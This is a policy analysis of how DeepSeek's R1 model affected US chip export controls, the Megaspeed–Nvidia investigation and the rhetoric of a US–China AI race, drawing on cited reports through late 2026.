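The Commerce Department began investigating the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed in 2024 for possible breaches of export controls, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

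The statement does not explain why BIS took no public action against Megaspeed for the next 17 months. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that blamed Nvidia's influence. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) adds that the newspaper relied on unnamed officials, who said Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators in August 2025 and told them he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and prosecutors have announced no charges against Megaspeed.

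When Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict Megaspeed, Trump offered a different explanation, suggesting that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. He added that he understood both sides. Nvidia's access to officials and the wish to protect the truce could both have contributed, but nobody can tell which mattered more without Commerce's internal records.

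The delay became hard to defend in November 2026. Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November after campaigning against the influence of large technology companies. Reports about Megaspeed and Nvidia followed within a week, and Huang resigned as chief executive. Senior Democrats on two congressional committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

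The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued the rule on remote access. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies very rarely disown authorship of their own regulations. Rhodium Group called the episode a coup by Bessent over the Commerce Department.

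The scandal probably triggered the rule, but support for it was older. BIS had asked for comments on remote access in 2023, the House had first passed a bill on it in 2024, and Wiley called the rule "long-awaited". Officials could hardly have drafted such a complicated rule in the week after the reports. The elections may also have mattered, since the administration could expect a hostile Congress to ask why it had left the gap open.

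BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November. Five of the six are Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and its subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. The journalist Annabelle Liang reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) that the sixth is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company owned by Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with one of those subsidiaries. All seven now need a licence for any goods covered by American export rules, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

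The official reason for the listing is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not claim any diversion had taken place. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before, so the listing will mainly make it harder for the company to get spare parts and other American technology. The listing is also a warning to other firms in the region, and to Alibaba, that Washington will act against those who help finance such purchases.

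The administration did not tighten everything that month. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had applied the Entity List's restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies, but it suspended this rule in November 2025 as part of the truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, BIS has to name each subsidiary it wants to restrict, as it did with Megaspeed's.

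### Does R1 explain any of this?

The rules did not become stricter as Chinese models improved, as they should have if R1 had been driving policy. The government approved H200 sales in December 2025, a month after Kimi K2 Thinking had set a new Chinese record on the ECI, and waited four months after K3 to restrict rentals. The trade truce explains the loosening better, but it cannot explain the tightening, which came just as Trump was about to meet Xi. The scandal is the most convincing explanation for the tightening.

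BIS didn't mention DeepSeek when it explained either of its main rules. In January 2026 it cited the benefits of American leadership in AI, and in November it cited the danger that rented chips could train models for weapons, spying and cyber attacks. Officials don't always state their real reasons, and K3 probably made some of them more willing to support the November rule. But the worry about rented chips was older than both R1 and K3.

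R1 probably had one indirect effect, which was to hasten the licence requirement for the H20 in April 2025. Without that requirement, Trump would have had no H20 restriction to trade away in July. His officials and Beijing both learned from that exchange that the US could trade chip controls for Chinese concessions.

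## How did R1 change the way people talk about a race?

The idea of an AI race with China was more than seven years old when R1 appeared, but R1 gave it a vivid example and a slogan, the "Sputnik moment". American companies and politicians mostly used DeepSeek to argue for things they already wanted. Chinese state media celebrated R1 as a defeat for American restrictions, while the Chinese government continued to plan for AI mainly as a tool for the economy.

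### The Sputnik comparison

On 26 January 2025 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an ally of President Trump, posted that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment", according to NTD's *Trump Says China's DeepSeek a 'Wake-Up Call' for US Tech Companies*. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and it alarmed many Americans.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, repeated the phrase the next day. In his speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he referred to "today's announcement from China", but DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and the news on the day he spoke was the fall in share prices. In a longer speech soon afterwards, published as Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he said DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's chart within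 hours of the announcement, though it took six days. He also went well beyond R1 and warned of what would happen if China were first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Trump reacted more cheerfully. He called R1 "a wakeup call for our industries", which he said had to concentrate on "competing to win", according to Steidler's *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*. He also called the low cost a positive, because American companies could copy the method and spend less. Some members of Congress saw no emergency. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* quotes the Republican senator Mike Rounds as saying that the United States was "on the right track".

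| | Sputnik 1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The Soviet state | A company funded by a hedge fund |
| Achievement | The first satellite | A model close to OpenAI's o1 |
| American position at the time | No satellite for almost four more months | Slightly ahead |
| Openness | Secret rocket design | Downloadable weights, published methods |
| Main American responses | NASA, the research agency ARPA and federal money for science teaching, all within a year | Bans on government devices, a licence requirement for the H20, tests of Chinese models |

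Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union could do something the United States had not yet done. The rocket that launched it was also a long-range missile, so Americans had reason to fear for their cities. R1 showed that a Chinese company could follow an American advance within months and publish the result. That mattered to American companies' profits and to the argument over chip controls, but R1 did not put China ahead.

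Congress responded to Sputnik by creating institutions that still exist. R1 caused or hastened no measures on that scale, and private companies had planned the largest AI investments before it came out.

The Sputnik comparison works better for the alarm that followed. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but the United States turned out to have more long-range missiles. Schumer had better evidence than Kennedy when he said that China was catching up, since R1 had just cut the measured gap. Even so, the politicians who took up the comparison were reacting to a stock market fall and an app's popularity, neither of which measured that gap.

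R1 made some companies hurry. Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases, and Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had trained its model, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (2025).

### Talk of a race before R1

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles soon described this as a contest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a sponsored magazine article from that period in which CSIS and the consultancy Booz Allen compared it to the space race. Also in 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One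 official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Companies soon also cited the race to argue against regulation. In 2018 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".

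Academics were criticising talk of an AI race before R1. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warned that a race, real or imagined, makes precautions and cooperation less likely. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) noted that several groups were trying to measure which country was ahead, and questioned whether it made sense to treat the two research communities as separate competitors.

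By the time R1 came out, the idea of an AI race with China had support in both parties. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives frequently presented AI as a contest between hostile countries and that several senators took up the theme. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Two days before R1's release, Axios reporters wrote that President Biden's top advisers had calculated every move on AI to keep China from winning. On 21 January, five days before Andreessen's post, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

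### Counting the language

A reliable estimate of how much R1 increased talk of a race would require counting the same words in speeches in Congress, newspapers and lobbying reports from the year before and the year after its release. The studies of the 2025 AI Action Plan show only who used this language shortly after R1.

In February, the White House had asked for suggestions for the plan, and it received 10,068 comments. About 755 came from organisations and the rest from individuals, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the comments closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to classify the full set. The model labelled each comment with up to two of six "worldviews", such as "accelerationist" or "national security hawk". In a trial, labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo matched Gemini's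 about 85% of the time.

After the model discarded 485 comments without usable content, 16 remained from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", which included private individuals. Carvão and colleagues found that the industry's submissions focused mainly on American leadership, national security and innovation, while civil society wrote more about trust, civil liberties and copyright. The groups that stressed competition most therefore sent less than 3% of the usable comments, though they probably had disproportionate influence.

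This is good evidence of a divide between industry and the public, but it isn't a count of race language. Carvão and colleagues told the model to label comments about a global AI race as "national security hawk", the same label it gave comments about military uses or export controls. All the comments also date from after R1, so they cannot show a change.

OpenAI's policy documents allow a rough comparison of its language before and after R1. It published its Economic Blueprint on 13 January 2025, a week before R1, and sent its Action Plan submission on 13 March. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the 15-page submission. The submission mentions DeepSeek by name eight times, seven of them in the introduction. It uses the word "race" only once, so a search for that word alone would miss most of the argument.

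OpenAI had already presented AI as a contest in its January document. According to RICentral, the company warned that $175 billion of investment would go to China-backed projects if the United States did not attract the money. R1 gave OpenAI a new example to support this argument.

### DeepSeek in OpenAI's list of requests

In the March submission, OpenAI (2025) conceded that R1 was "at best on par with several US models" but said it mattered as "a gauge of the state of this competition". It argued that DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and that the government should adopt five groups of proposals to protect that lead. OpenAI acknowledged that the proposals came from the Economic Blueprint, with the part on copyright updated.

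Other sources confirm that much of the list predates R1. AGORA's *AI in America*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises the January document's proposals as nationwide rules, common export policies, infrastructure and education. Notebookcheck reports that the document already included a complaint about nearly 700 state bills. *OpenAI touts AI infrastructure*, a November blog post (onut, 2024), shows that some of the infrastructure proposals were even older.

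| Request in March 2025 | Older than R1? |
|---|---|
| Override state laws on frontier AI | Mostly: OpenAI asked for nationwide rules in January |
| Loosen chip exports to friendly countries and keep strict controls on China | Partly: the AI Diffusion rule, which OpenAI wanted to amend, came out on the same day as the Blueprint |
| Let companies train models on copyrighted works | Partly: OpenAI called this an update |
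| Speed up data centres and power lines through special economic zones and a pact with allies | Yes: OpenAI proposed the zones and a North American pact in November 2024 |
| Buy and use more AI in government | Probably: OpenAI said this came from the Blueprint |

DeepSeek's success supports some of these requests much more than others. On copyright, OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would use any data they liked, and that if American companies could not do the same, "the race for AI is effectively over". But R1's main advances were in efficient design and in training on problems whose answers software could check, so they provide little evidence that access to copyrighted books or articles decides who leads. R1 provides even less evidence about the effect of state laws, since almost all of the 781 state bills OpenAI complained about were only proposals.

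OpenAI suggested that the government could extend export controls to chips needed for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning. This was a minor request, but it is the one that fits R1 best. OpenAI did not mention DeepSeek in that request. Elsewhere it called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" without citing evidence for either description.

Other companies drew different policy conclusions from the same rivalry. Anthropic also raised concerns about R1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*, but asked for stricter export controls and mandatory tests of models that might threaten national security. Meta said that controls on open model weights would only weaken the United States. IBM said that restricting open-source AI would slow the country's ability "to win this technological race". These positions match the companies'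 businesses, since Meta and IBM release open models and Anthropic doesn't.

Politicians also invoked the race to support different policies. David Sacks said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI. In 2025, according to Abiri, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the country would lose to China without it. The House passed the ban, but it did not become law. When Trump approved sales of the H200 chip to China that December, Schumer objected that the sales would help China win the race (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump's Reckless Decision*). Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

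The AI Action Plan opened by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI and, as The Hill reports, added that America had to win "just like we won the space race".

### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2025 that the story of a race between the US and China "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". The passage appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but almost everyone promoting the strong version of the story is in the West. By his account, there is a race to AGI, but it is mainly between US-based companies.

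Transformer's article, which draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, adds that people who spread the story of a race often profit from it. Palantir and Scale AI warned of China while seeking military contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on winning, then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. Their financial interests don't make the claim false. Transformer also discloses that its main funder supported CSET and RAND, two of the institutions it credits with shaping Biden's chip policy.

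A second group of critics worries more about the consequences. Abiri says sacrificing safety rules to win the race makes sense only if three things are true: the lead will last, regulation seriously slows innovation, and the extra speed makes the country safer. R1 is strong evidence against the first, because it showed that a rival can cut the lead to a few months, and a lead that short offers little security in exchange for weaker rules. The reply is that even a few months could be decisive if AI soon starts improving itself rapidly.

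In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers. The United States might lose the race it started. A race could also make war more likely, by encouraging countries to automate nuclear decisions and making each side unsure how strong the other is. And either country might build an AI that nobody can control, in which case it would matter little who was first. They think China is not yet committed to racing to superintelligence, and that American policy could provoke it to start.

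People can argue that the race is real without showing that Beijing wants AGI, because China can gain military and economic advantages from AI that falls far short of it, and the United States has reason to care about those. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, whatever the government's plans. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) investment and a report that China had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States.

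Rivalry can also become real because both sides act on it. Rhodium Group describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as a snowball effect, in which a "cornered China" looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a similar loop, in which governments cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, and people then take these as proof of the race.

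The critics' case is strongest against the claim that Beijing is racing to build AGI first, and much weaker against the well-supported claim that the United States and China compete for power and markets. American politicians often cite evidence of that broader competition to justify the urgency of a race to AGI.

### How China saw R1

On 17 February 2025 President Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and Huawei's Ren Zhengfei. The invitation was a clear sign of official approval for DeepSeek. But the meeting is weak evidence of a new push for AGI, because its main purpose was to reassure private companies after years of tight regulation, and other guests ran companies that made cars, batteries and animal feed.

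State media did use the language of a race. Three days before the meeting, the news agency Xinhua described R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead of the United States, according to Liu and Widder. China was not ahead by the broad measurements. In March, another Xinhua article said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI. These articles are evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the story of a race is almost entirely Western, although boasting about a lead is different from planning a race to AGI.

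Liu and Widder compared how officials and internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1. American officials treated DeepSeek's Nvidia chips as evidence of leaks in the export controls, while Xinhua treated them as evidence that the controls had failed. Reddit users were mainly interested in Nvidia's share price. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, engineers celebrated R1 but pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. These are summaries of the dominant themes, so they do not show how common each view was.

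Some Chinese academics also saw R1 in terms of rivalry. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, part of a discussion at Fudan University in Shanghai, Wang (2025) wrote that DeepSeek had taught the whole population about AI but frightened its American competitors. He called AI a key bargaining chip in geopolitics.

By 2026 "DeepSeek moment" had become a set phrase, and Chinese state outlets disagreed about what it meant. In June Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026) said it followed the same logic as "Sputnik moment", a sudden discovery that a rival had caught up. Two weeks later People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejected the comparison as Cold War thinking. It said China develops technology to benefit humanity, "not to outcompete rival powers", but its list of Chinese breakthroughs included hypersonic systems, which are mainly weapons.

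Government plans are better evidence of China's aims than newspaper articles. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralize control of China's computing power, which a large state AGI project would need.

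These documents would not reveal a secret programme. China's caution may also reflect its shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese developers have fewer chips and less money, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on scale. If so, their goals could change once they had more chips. But as of late 2026, there is little sign that R1 turned Chinese policy towards a race for AGI.

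### The size of the lead and the case for slowing down

People often used the phrase "DeepSeek moment" in the summer of 2026. Global Times reported in June that many media outlets had called Zhipu's GLM-5.2 "another DeepSeek moment" after it came second in a public vote on coding ability. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, The Standard called it AI's "next DeepSeek Moment". With two such moments in two months, the phrase no longer implied a shock like Sputnik and meant little more than a strong, cheap Chinese model.

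The old arguments continued too. In August Zuckerberg called for action to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", much as he had told the Senate eight years earlier. In September Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

By late 2026, some leading developers wanted to slow down, which made the size of the American lead a practical question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Whether the United States can do this without falling behind depends on how long Chinese developers need to match the best American models.

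On the ECI, Chinese developers took six to nine and a half months to pass three leading American models of 2025. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a fifth and a half of that lead. If the lead were only "a matter of weeks", as Ryan Fedasiuk wrote after K3, one wait could use up all of it.

In Amodei's example from early 2025, the United States might use a quarter of its lead for safety. A quarter of the measured lead would be about six to ten weeks, close to the shorter wait he now proposes. But companies would have to wait again before each big advance, and each wait would shrink the lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

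That is why many supporters of slowing down also want stricter chip controls, as Rhodium Group explains. But stricter controls would give China more reason to believe it is in a race, and the United States could use the extra time to pull further ahead.

If Beijing is not trying to build superintelligence first, the United States can slow down with less risk, even with a short lead. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend that the United States improve safety both alone and with China. The size of the lead would matter less under an agreement that bound both countries, since neither would have to give up its position for the other's benefit. But talk of a race makes such an agreement harder to reach. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer that at a meeting in Shanghai just after the AI Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line had undercut people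 in China who were arguing for safety rules.
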